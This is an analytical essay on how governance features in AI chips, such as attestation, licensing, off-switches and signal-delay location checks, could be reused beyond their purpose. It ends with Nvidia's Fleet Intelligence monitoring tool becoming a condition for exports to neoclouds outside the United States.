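# Design choices that keep AI chip governance features to a narrow purpose

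## What AI chip governance features do and how they can be reused

AI chips are processors designed for the heavy computation needed to train and run AI models. Data centres use the most capable ones by the thousand, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia dominates their design, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates their fabrication. Governments can therefore count and withhold these chips, which they cannot do with algorithms, and the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. The restrictions led to smuggling, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up.

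An export rule takes effect when a chip is sold. After that, neither the seller nor the licensing official has a dependable way to learn where the chip went or what it computes. Governance features would provide one. The term covers any function in an AI chip, its firmware or its supporting software that lets an outside party verify or restrict how the owner uses the chip. But a function that can find a smuggled chip can also find any other chip. Reuse here means using a governance feature for a purpose other than the one that justified its adoption.

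### From a key to an off-switch

AI chip governance features rely on pairs of cryptographic keys. In each pair, the private key stays secret and produces signatures, while the public key, which anyone may hold, checks them. According to Ansari's (2026) survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia fuses keys onto the H100 at manufacture. Those keys are the basis of the chip's root of trust, the small part that holds them and checks the first code to run. Each piece of code then checks the next, so a flaw in the root of trust undermines every later check.

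The root of trust mainly checks firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip's circuits. The vendor signs each release with a private key that never leaves the company. The chip holds the matching public key and will not start code whose signature fails. This stops thieves and owners from running altered firmware, but the signature proves only who released the code, not what it does. Whoever holds the signing key can therefore give the chip new behaviour after the sale.

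Another weakness of signatures is that they do not expire, so an owner could reinstall an old release with a known vulnerability and the chip would accept its signature as genuine. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only increase. Each release carries a number, and the chip will not run a release whose number is lower than the counter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such counters, for instance by burning one tiny fuse for each step, though it discusses them more for numbering licences than firmware. If a release adds location reporting and raises the counter, rollback protection also prevents anyone from going back to the version without it.

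Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity or state, such as which firmware it is running. An outsider sends a fresh challenge, the chip signs its answer with a private key it holds, and the outsider checks the signature against the public key on record. The outsider can trust the answer only if nobody else has the private key. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) says any attestation assumes that the manufacturer does not know this key, since a manufacturer with a copy could forge statements from chips it sold years ago. O'Gara and colleagues prefer designs in which the chip generates its own key pair, so that no copy of the private key ever exists outside the chip.

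These parts support three functions. Reporting combines attestation with a measurement, such as the chip's location or a count of operations. Licensing lets the chip work only with a signed permission, which may expire. Shutdown disables the chip, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) recommends building this into the hardware as a defence against theft and diversion. Turning one function into another takes little change. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips with a built-in compliance processor, presents location checks as a way to detect diverted chips, and in the next sentence adds that chips could stop working when they cannot prove that they are near a trusted landmark. Both uses rely on the same measurement and differ only in what happens as a result.

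### Three kinds of reuse

Governance features can be reused for surveillance, that is, to learn who is computing what. Suppose a regulator collects power and network readings from data centres to check that nobody exceeds a legal cap on training. Ansari reports that classifiers using such readings identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. If the regulator combined the readings with a register of chip owners, it would also learn which laboratory had begun a large training run and on what day. Nobody has systematically tested whether the classifiers remain as accurate when companies deliberately disguise their workloads, but a company that does not know about the surveillance has no reason to disguise anything.

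Chip licensing could be used to enforce sanctions against a buyer who acquired its chips lawfully. If a cloud company in a third country buys chips with every required permit, and the US government extends its export controls to that country two years later, the company ordinarily keeps the chips it has and loses only future orders. But if the chips need a renewed licence to run, the licence provider can stop them from working by refusing to renew it. Ansari describes withholding a licence as a remedy for chips diverted to a forbidden place, but it would work equally well on chips that never moved. Export rules can also change quickly. Gomes recounts that in January 2025 the United States issued a worldwide licensing scheme with caps on computing power for each country, then withdrew it in May.

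Commercial control means that a vendor ties the use of a chip to payment or shuts out rivals. O'Gara and colleagues give an example, which they present as a benefit. Nvidia sells gaming cards more cheaply than data-centre chips, and some customers have linked large numbers of gaming cards to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. If the cards could report their workload, Nvidia could catch those customers and keep each product in its intended market. The feature would protect the price of data-centre chips, whatever the policy reason for installing it.

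### The case for expecting reuse

Jai Vipra's *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024) is the best-known statement of the worry. It centres on function creep, the extension of a law, rule or technology beyond its intended purpose. Police forces may introduce facial recognition to find missing children, she writes, and soon use it for mass surveillance. Working hardware controls would likewise let a government monitor and stop any computing it found inconvenient, including ordinary business in a state that favours certain corporations. She also compares the controls with digital rights management, the software locks that publishers put on films and books, which tied buyers to one provider and concentrated markets. She thinks temporary chip licences could do the same, since they let a supplier or a third party decide how customers may use hardware they have already paid for.

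Vipra's passage is weak evidence that reuse is likely. She says that government control "can lead to" function creep, and her one example, from policing, cannot show how often it does. Gomes cites her for the view that the trajectory is "likely rather than speculative", which is a stronger claim than she makes in the passage he relies on. However, she does later treat creep as the part of hardware controls that would survive even if the controls failed to hold back China's chip industry.

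Proponents of governance features count adaptability as an advantage. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests that new export rules could be applied through "a simple software update". It also says that the features, once mandatory, "need not be used immediately". O'Gara and colleagues write that researchers cannot foresee every policy use and should give governments a set of tools to adopt or decline. This approach is sensible for anyone unsure what AI will require of governments in five years, but it also means planning for purposes nobody has yet stated.

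The official purpose of a chip feature can also end before the hardware wears out. One use that CNAS considered was the reporting of large training runs under a US executive order of October 2023. The White House revoked that order within fifteen months, in January 2025. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between eighteen months and four years to make the features secure enough. Chips designed to serve the order would therefore have reached customers with the feature still in place after its first justification was gone.

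Ansari groups the wider objections under privacy, sovereignty, and regulatory capture and abuse, and holds that better engineering alone cannot remove them. The privacy objection is that any monitoring collects information about what customers do with their machines. Techniques that reveal less also weaken verification to some degree. The sovereignty objection is that the few states that control chip production, above all the United States, would gain power over everyone who imports chips. Ansari contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, which works with the consent of member states and cannot switch off a reactor remotely. The third group concerns who controls the features. Leading AI companies could shape the rules to disadvantage academic and open-source rivals, and an authoritarian government could use a chip registry against its opponents.

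Distrust can also widen a feature that began narrow. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how states might check each other's restraint in AI, points out that states that do not trust chip monitoring may demand full visibility of every workload instead. A feature designed to report only a little could therefore lead to more surveillance than its designers wanted if other states do not trust its reports.

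### What CNAS answers

CNAS replies that governance features can work without secretly monitoring users and without back doors, which are hidden ways into a chip that would weaken its security. Such features invite comparison with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with built-in government access and that was never widely used. In the CNAS design, the user makes a claim, for example about how much computation a training run used, and the chip's hardware lets a regulator confirm it. The work runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor, so the regulator can rely on the answer without seeing sensitive data. Enforcement relies on operating licences that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. CNAS would apply these features mainly to data-centre chips already under export controls, which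 excludes nearly every device that people own.

The reply is correct that a regulator can check a great deal without secret access, but it covers only what the features require and doesn't address critics' worry about what else they permit. The CNAS design includes a security module that blocks the chip unless its firmware is up to date, so users would have "no choice but to update" when the vendor repairs a flaw. The same module would force users to install any other change the vendor signed. The user's claim is also not entirely voluntary, since CNAS suggests operating licences for cases where a user refuses a legally required verification.

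*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a different answer, arguing that governments alarmed enough to adopt such a scheme would probably seek some form of oversight anyway. O'Gara and colleagues add that authoritarian states already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so the extra harm from chip features is unclear. Both points weaken the charge that governance features would create surveillance that would not otherwise exist. They are weaker responses to concerns about sanctions and commercial control, because a licence or shutdown command gives someone the means to stop a chip that another company owns, which a general wish for oversight does not.

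### Five limits and a test for them

Designers have proposed several ways to keep a feature to its purpose, and five of them recur in the cases below. A feature can report only what the policy needs, such as the chip's rough location, and nothing about what the chip is computing. The design can use expiring licences instead of remote shutdown. Several parties can share the signing key, so that none can authorise a change alone. The vendor can publish the firmware, so that outsiders can read what it does. The law or the chip can set an end date for the feature or for the authority to use it.

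Each limit keeps something out of the system: a measurement, a command, one party's power to sign alone, a secret, or an unlimited term. The limit holds only until someone adds that thing. Each case can therefore be tested by asking what is missing, who could add it and how, and whether an outsider would notice.

A policy might require the H100 to report only its location. But the chip already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, as Ansari notes. To report those too, the system would only need a function that signs the readings and sends them out, which Nvidia could supply in firmware. Owners can reset today's counters, so the readings would not satisfy a treaty inspector, but someone who only wants to know which customers are training large models can accept less reliable readings.

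The route matters most because it largely determines how fast a limit can fail and who will notice. Many features depend on a server outside the chip that checks attestations, issues licences or measures distance. Its operator can keep longer records, share them with another agency or stop serving certain customers, with immediate effect and without changing any chip. A customer would notice being refused service, but nobody outside the operator would notice an extra copy of the log. One company may also hold every role involved. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* gives the example of Intel, which designs and makes the processors behind its SGX and TDX secure-computing systems and also runs the attestation service for them.

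A firmware update takes longer to write and test than a change on a server, and it needs the signing key, but it reaches chips already sold. For the short term, CNAS proposes updates that would add an early form of operating licence to exported chips. An update also leaves more of a trace, because the owner receives a file and can see that it differs from the last one. The owner may be able to decline the update if the design does not force it. Learning what the new code does is much harder when the vendor keeps the source secret.

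Developing new silicon takes eighteen months to four years, and Ansari allows a further four years for the new chips to spread widely enough. Gomes expects chips already in use to keep running for years outside any hardware regime. If a function needs a circuit that a chip lacks, no order to the vendor can add that circuit to chips already sold. But if the circuit is present and dormant, a firmware update, or perhaps a message from a server, is enough to activate it.

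Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a chip lacks a circuit or has one that is inactive. O'Gara and colleagues warn that as chips grow more complex, defenders have more trouble finding hidden circuits. Vipra argues that other countries cannot verify that the United States has not kept a secret back door.

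## Location checks by signal delay

A location check by signal delay needs no new circuit, because current AI chips already have the network connection and message-signing private key it uses. The check measures only the time a chip takes to answer a server. A regulator can often use that time to determine whether an exported chip has ended up in China, without revealing what the chip is computing. This is the clearest example of a governance feature that reports only the quantity a policy needs.

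### From answering time to distance

A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer. The chip replies with an attestation that includes the number, and the server stops the timer when the reply arrives. Because the number is new each time, the chip's owner cannot reuse an old reply.

No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be:

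distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two is needed because the signal covers the distance twice. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, worked out the method for AI chips in 2024. Its paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives the formula for a one-way trip, with light travelling through optical fibre at about 200,000 km/s, or two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The server can time a round trip by itself, whereas timing a one-way trip requires trustworthy clocks at both ends, and the chip's owner would control one of them.

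If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away at fibre speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km/s, the limit is 900 km. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,200 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there under either limit. It could still be in Singapore, in Malaysia or on Sumatra, and this one reply is not enough to tell which.

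Other places leave less room for delay. IAPS puts Seoul about 600 km from the Chinese port of Qingdao, and Gdańsk in Poland about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. For each pair, the formula gives the longest reply time that still rules out the second location.

| Server in | Place to rule out | Distance | Slowest reply, fibre speed | Slowest reply, vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
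| Singapore | Mainland China | 2,200 km | 22 ms | 14.7 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdańsk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

A chip near Singapore comfortably passes the location check with a 6 ms reply, but a chip near Seoul would not pass with the same reply time if the server used the stricter assumption that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

### Why delay can only widen the limit

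An owner can delay a reply by holding it back or sending it through a distant network. Congestion and the time the chip takes to sign the reply also add delay. Each extra millisecond raises the upper limit on the chip's distance by 100 km at fibre speed, or 150 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. The owner of a chip in China can therefore make it look further from Singapore than it is, but not nearer. If a chip in Singapore replies slowly, the server can't rule out that the chip is in China, but the delay doesn't show that it is there.

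This guarantee is absolute only if the check assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Radio and satellite links carry signals faster than fibre does, so a smuggler using one could place a chip up to 50% farther away than a limit based on fibre speed allows. Some schemes set an even tighter limit, based on the measured speed of typical internet traffic between landmarks instead of a physical maximum. IAPS warns that an adversary could beat these schemes with dark fibre, a private cable without the usual congestion and detours. Assuming vacuum speed is safest, but it can prevent honest owners from proving where their chips are. After a moderate amount of experimentation with real network timings, IAPS expected that nearby chips would often respond too slowly to verify their location under this assumption, perhaps in more than half of cases. It thought that calibrating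 the landmarks might reduce the problem and left the solution to further work.

The method is also coarse because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest path. IAPS traced a packet from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm twice and covered 11,050 km, against 7,500 km in a straight line. The server measures only the total time, so it cannot distinguish a detour from real distance. Using several landmarks helps, since each measurement places the chip within a circle around that landmark, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. IAPS cites an algorithm with a median error under 10 km, given excellent landmark coverage. But according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), an analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that even in the best conditions such a system could hardly do better than about 20 km. That accuracy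 is enough to show that a chip has left the country, but not always to tell apart two data centres in one region.

GPS is far more precise than signal delay, to within 3 to 100 metres in most cases, but researchers have built equipment to fake its signals for about $200, and the signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre. Export enforcement does not need this precision, so signal delay is the better choice even without considering privacy.

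Physics and internet routing limit how precise a location check can be. Within that limit, precision depends on the number of landmarks and their distance from the chip. An operator that began with one server in Singapore could add a dozen around the region, and the chips would respond to them the same way, unless their firmware accepted challenges only from a fixed list of servers. The 600 km circle could then shrink towards the size of a city without any change to the chips.

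The check also locates the key rather than the chip. If a smuggler copied the private key out of a chip and loaded it into a machine in Singapore, that machine would pass every check while the chip ran in Shenzhen. The method therefore depends on the root of trust to prevent the key from being copied.

### What else the server learns

Besides a distance, each reply gives the server a signature that identifies the individual chip. It also comes from a network address, which often points to a particular data centre or its internet provider. The reply also shows that the chip was switched on and connected at that moment. If the server's operator keeps these records, frequent checks create a history of when each chip was running and when it moved. Monthly checks leave 12 entries a year for each chip, while hourly checks leave 8,760, enough to show the week in which a company brought a new cluster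 into service.

IAPS says that its mechanisms would not allow "any kind of invasive, unilateral monitoring" and would let owners make verifiable claims about where their chips are. But its paper also lists uses well beyond detecting smuggling. Regulators could notice a change in a chip's usual response time and suspect that someone had moved it, although a change in the data centre's network would look the same. They could also find large clusters, infer that somebody was training an AI model there, and roughly estimate the model's size.

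IAPS says that finding clusters would be impractical with location errors of more than several kilometres, and delay measurements are rarely more accurate than that. But the operator might still find clusters, because it also holds the chips' identities and addresses. If ten thousand chips respond from neighbouring addresses with almost identical delays, they are probably in one building. IAPS also recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry. If the registry recorded which company bought each chip, the operator would know whose building it was. The paper's only mention of privacy in this connection is a footnote acknowledging that fine-grained locations may have drawbacks.

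The check does not reveal what work a chip is doing. The reply depends on the random number and the key, and neither changes with the model that a customer is training. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* criticises this limit, because a chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same. El Español adds that a check cannot distinguish an authorised company from another customer in the same building. The same limit protects an owner who is worried about surveillance, because someone would have to add another measurement and the software to send it in order to see the content of the work.

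A delay check does not show who is using a chip, which gives a government worried about China's access to computing power a reason to ask for more information. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Singapore without moving it, and the chip would pass every check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes growing interest in the US Congress in restricting remote access to advanced chips through the cloud. There are signs that the reporting could widen in response. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the 2025 bill to require location checks postponed performance throttling and telemetry pending a feasibility study, rather than ruling them out. Nvidia's own location tool already collects power use and temperature alongside network delay, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*.

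### Designs that reveal less

Running location checks less often is the simplest way to reduce what they reveal. Moving a rack of servers to another country takes days at least, so a monthly check would still find most chips that had been moved permanently. However, a smuggled chip could work for up to a month before it missed a check or answered too slowly.

A second choice is to give the regulator a yes-or-no answer instead of a measurement. CNAS (2025) recommended that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. The regulator would then need only a yes or no for each chip, not its location. But the landmark server still needs the delay to work out the answer, and its operator can see the address the reply came from. The owner could hide the address behind a relay, but each millisecond the relay adds increases the chip's possible distance from the server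 by 100 km. The yes-or-no form therefore limits the data the regulator holds much more than the data the server operator holds.

The operator could delete each measurement as soon as the check has a result. That would prevent a movement history from building up, but it would also remove the baseline needed to notice a sudden change in delay, as well as records that a prosecutor might want. Keeping only the measurements from failed checks would preserve most of the evidence about suspicious chips while storing almost nothing about ordinary ones.

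Who runs the servers also matters. A chip vendor can match each key to a customer and has commercial reasons to care where its products go. Nvidia's tool relies on servers that Nvidia runs, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported before the tool's release. An independent operator that knew each chip only by its public key would have less information to combine with the delays. Independence from the vendor is not enough, however, because a cloud provider running a landmark server could learn when a competitor's chips came online. IAPS says landmark servers typically belong to cloud providers or large telecommunications firms.

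Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a variant that reveals even less. Neighbouring systems keep confirming to one another that they are still there, so an outsider learns that they are together but not exactly where they are. Stealing a few servers would interrupt the confirmations but moving the whole group would not, so the variant is more useful against theft from a data centre than against a buyer who planned to divert everything from the start.

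If the operator went back on these choices, an owner could detect some of the changes in its own network logs, where more frequent challenges or challenges from new servers would appear. Longer data retention would not appear there, so the owner needs an auditor with access to the server to check for it.

### Cost and feasibility

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a delay-based system could run purely in software and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The ability to show that a chip is outside a restricted country seemed to IAPS worth adding to chips as soon as possible, while finding a chip anywhere in the world, with no prior idea of its location, still had unresolved difficulties. The narrower feature was therefore closer to being ready, and a government that wanted only to catch smuggling had little reason to wait for the broader one.

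Later accounts agree that adding delay checks would take little technical work. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia's chips already have the necessary hardware and would need only a firmware update to communicate with the landmarks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. The main gap is coverage of chips in transit or in a warehouse. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the method reveals little about them because a chip must be running and connected to respond. The paper suggests using delay checks as a first line of detection, then sending an inspector or requesting a video tour when something looks wrong.

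*Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, makes the most detailed comparison of costs. Feldgoise summarised it in an October 2026 interview with Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?* The report reviews physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and delay checks met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating for each the cost of a method and the number of diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks in any scenario.

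This finding is about value for money, not about whether delay checks find most smuggled chips. Feldgoise says that the method has serious limitations and that inspections remain a useful supplement. The simulations also rely on assumptions about how much smuggling there is. Tavenner cites one estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 per cent of the trade is hidden, and that the exact amount of smuggling location checks would deter is unknowable. Testing a method across millions of scenarios is a sensible way to handle such uncertainty, and a ranking that holds in all of them deserves more weight than any single cost figure.

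The low cost of delay checks makes them easier to reuse beyond their original purpose. For an inspection, someone has to travel to the site and usually be let in by a host, so an agency has to choose which sites are worth inspecting, and everyone at the site knows that the inspection happened. An additional delay check costs almost nothing, so an agency that began by checking the exports most likely to be smuggled could extend the checks to every chip it can reach without a larger budget.

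### Changing the list of permitted places

A delay check measures how far a chip is from a server. Whether that distance is acceptable depends on a list of permitted or forbidden places. Governments write the list in their export rules, and the operator copies it to the server, not the chip. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* quotes the list in a US rule on renting out exported hardware remotely: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. If a government amends the rule to add another place, the operator can load the new list the same day.

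Governments can also loosen export rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the United States reopened a licensed route for selling Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026. A reply showing that an H200 was in China would have pointed to smuggling a few months earlier, but the same reply could now come from a chip sold under license.

A changed list would also affect a cloud company that bought its chips lawfully before its country came under export controls. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur agreed to location checks because they would catch smugglers. If the US government restricted chip exports to Malaysia, the server would apply the new list to the next reply, or to the last one it had stored, and the company's chips would go from permitted to forbidden. Nobody would have to write firmware, use a signing key or take a new kind of measurement to reuse the checks this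 way, and the company might learn of the change only from its consequences.

The method's imprecision would make it somewhat harder to add Malaysia to the list of restricted countries. Malaysia is only about a kilometre from Singapore across a strait, and no delay check can distinguish between places that close together. If Malaysia were listed, the check could no longer show that a chip in Singapore was outside a restricted country, however quickly the chip responded. The government would have to accept many unresolved cases in Singapore or find another way to clear them.

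If the system only reports chips in places the list rules out, the government learns which companies to investigate or refuse future sales, but their chips keep running. IAPS also discusses region locking, in which a chip stops or loses some of its capacity when nobody can verify its location, and compares it to printer cartridges that work only in printers from the same region. With such a lock, a change to the list could stop lawfully bought chips. An ordinary slow connection could also stop them, if chips in their declared locations fail the strictest version of the check as often as IAPS feared.

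The law could limit location checks to finding diverted chips, even though the chip itself cannot enforce that limit. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the American bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, which calls for checks on whether a chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". On a plain reading, a chip that stayed where its licence allowed has not been diverted, even if its host country later becomes a destination of concern. But the server would return the same result for a smuggled chip and a lawful one in the same city, so officials would have to compare each result with the original licence to tell them apart.

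Under the CNAS proposal, the owner proves a specific claim, which would at least make a change of purpose visible. If an owner had been proving that its chips were not in China, the server's operator would have to ask it to prove that they were not in Malaysia either, and the owner would learn of the new purpose before answering. This protection depends on the owner starting each check, because if the server can challenge the chip directly, its operator can apply a new list without asking the owner anything.

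## How Nvidia's optional monitoring tool became an export condition

The operator of a location check can change who has to take part as easily as it can change the list of permitted places. Nvidia did so in November 2026, when it made its free, previously optional monitoring service for data centres compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nobody has reported that Nvidia altered a chip or rewrote the software to do this.

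### From offer to requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia announced that it was developing software to help data-centre operators look after large numbers of chips. Customers would choose whether to install it. Nvidia listed five uses, none of them related to exports: keeping power within budget, monitoring how busy the chips and their connections were, finding hot spots, checking that machines had consistent software settings, and catching failing parts early. Nvidia promised that the software would only read data, and promised to publish the source code of the part running on customers' machines. It also said that its chips had no kill switches.

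In the same month, Reuters reported that the software could also estimate a chip's location. According to TRT World's account of that report, Nvidia had privately demonstrated the capability, and sources familiar with the technology described it as a means of preventing smuggling. The White House and lawmakers from both parties had been pressing for action against smuggling. In an early assessment, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs wrote that the service was unlikely to be much use against smugglers because operators could decline to take part.

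Nvidia released the service in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. On 6 November, Bloomberg reported its first compulsory use. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's report, new cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status Nvidia gives to approved providers. The service remained voluntary otherwise, and it was unclear whether existing partners would have to enrol. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* links the condition to the US government's frustration over chips reaching China through smuggling networks in the region.

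The US government then tightened its own rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, announced a rule on remote access on 16 November that took effect three days later. Its main threshold, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, is 12 million points of processing performance, the rule's measure of computing power. An overseas data centre that supplies more than this to companies headquartered in China needs a US licence. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that companies also need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high.

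On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States. It described the service as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), presented Fleet Intelligence as new technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" and didn't mention maintenance.

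Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That number shows how widely customers have installed the tool but, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, not how well it works against diversion. Nvidia's announcement also didn't give the share of those GPUs that belong to foreign neoclouds.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

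The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that holds GPUs. The agent collects readings from the server, its GPUs, the links between them and the network, and streams them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. In its technical post of May 2026 Nvidia listed what operators can follow this way:

- how busy each GPU is and how much power it draws
- its temperature
- its memory bandwidth, meaning how fast data moves in and out of its memory
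- errors and signs of failing parts
- the versions and settings of its drivers and firmware

The service compares new readings with past ones, suggests repairs and sends alerts by email or Slack. Customers can view the results on a dashboard, either for their whole fleet or for one "compute zone", a group of machines enrolled at the same site.

Fleet Intelligence also runs an integrity check every day, or whenever the customer asks for one. The agent obtains measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, signed with credentials held on the chip, and sends them to a separate Nvidia attestation service. That service compares them with reference values that Nvidia creates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence. A pass means the GPU is genuine and its firmware is a version Nvidia recognises.

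The integrity check would help inspectors detect replica servers. According to Exame, US prosecutors allege that smugglers used replicas to deceive inspectors while about $510 million worth of equipment went to China within a few weeks in 2025. A replica might satisfy an inspector who counts boxes, but it cannot produce a valid signature because it has no genuine chip inside.

However, the check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, gets the monitoring without the attestation. For those chips, the record depends on reports from an agent running on a server the customer controls. The customer could alter the agent or feed it false readings, and Nvidia would have no signature from the chip to check them against.

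It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence establishes location. Reuters described a function that estimates it from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's own servers. Nvidia did not mention this method in its May post, and referred to location only as a way of grouping machines on the dashboard. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia also did not specify in November how it would verify location for audits. If an auditor saw only the name of a compute zone, a customer could send a rack of servers to Shenzhen and leave it listed under "Kuala Lumpur". A signed and timed reply to Nvidia's servers would be much harder to fake.

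### What an export audit needs

To check whether a chip is still where its licence allows, an auditor needs to know which chip it is, roughly where it is, and when somebody last checked. The integrity result is also useful, because altered firmware could make the other information unreliable. But most of what Fleet Intelligence collects is for maintenance.

| Reading | Use in running a data centre | Use in auditing a chip's location |
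|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Keeping an inventory | Needed to match the chip with its sale |
| Location | Grouping machines by site | Needed, usually only to the level of a country |
| Integrity result | Finding altered or outdated firmware | Useful as a check on the other answers |
| Errors | Replacing failing parts | Slight, though a fault may explain why a chip went silent |
| Utilisation | Finding idle chips | None |
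| Power and temperature | Controlling costs and overheating | None |
| Memory bandwidth and chip-to-chip links | Finding bottlenecks | None |

The readings that an audit does not need can still reveal a lot about a business. Utilisation shows how much of its capacity a neocloud is selling, and whether a large customer has just arrived or left. Nvidia could use that information when it negotiates the next sale. Nvidia also runs its own cloud, DGX Cloud, with hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so some of the companies that must send it these readings may be its competitors. Power and network readings can reveal even more, since the classifiers in Ansari's survey used such data to recognise AI training.

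A narrower tool looks feasible. The integrity check already reduces detailed measurements to a pass or a fail, and a location check could do the same. Nvidia could offer neoclouds a version of the agent that sends only the signed identity and the timed reply, and collect maintenance readings only from customers who want the dashboard. In December 2025, Nvidia called the telemetry "customer managed and customizable", which suggests that customers can already choose some of what they send. It did not say in November whether a neocloud under the requirement may switch off everything an audit does not need.

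### Which of the original limits still hold

When Nvidia announced the service, it was optional and customers installed it themselves. It could only read data, and anyone would be able to inspect the agent's code. Some customers can no longer refuse the service, but none of the other three features is known to have been dropped.

That freedom was the easiest to remove because it was a term on which Nvidia offered the software, not part of the technology, and Nvidia could change it on its own. The change required no new signing key, firmware update or consent from anyone who had already installed the tool, and it came before Congress had passed a law requiring location checks. Nvidia could extend the requirement to universities or American cloud companies in the same way, though they would at least know about it because Nvidia would have to tell them to install the tool.

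Nvidia has not published penalties for neoclouds that fail to comply, as TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* points out, but it can refuse to sell to them. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia previously put Megaspeed, a company under investigation by the US Justice Department, on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Demand for Nvidia's chips still exceeds supply, according to Faisal, so a neocloud that loses its place in the queue may have no good alternative.

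This helps explain why customers might readily accept the tool. Martin interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm with a regional hub in Malaysia. If promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help his customers get approval for GPUs, Rudometkin said, "by all means, we're going to do it". He was more worried about delay. Honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and he feared that the new US rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". Martin does not report any objection from Rudometkin to the data the tool collects.

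Rudometkin represents only one supplier, and he may be willing to install the tool only because of the export rules. Some customers did want it for its original purpose. In Nvidia's May post, Chuan Li, chief scientific officer of the American cloud company Lambda, praised its alerts for catching failures and giving early warning of others. Lambda could decide whether that benefit justified sharing its data. A foreign neocloud that refuses to share data would now probably lose access to chips, so its consent is much weaker evidence that it finds the collection reasonable.

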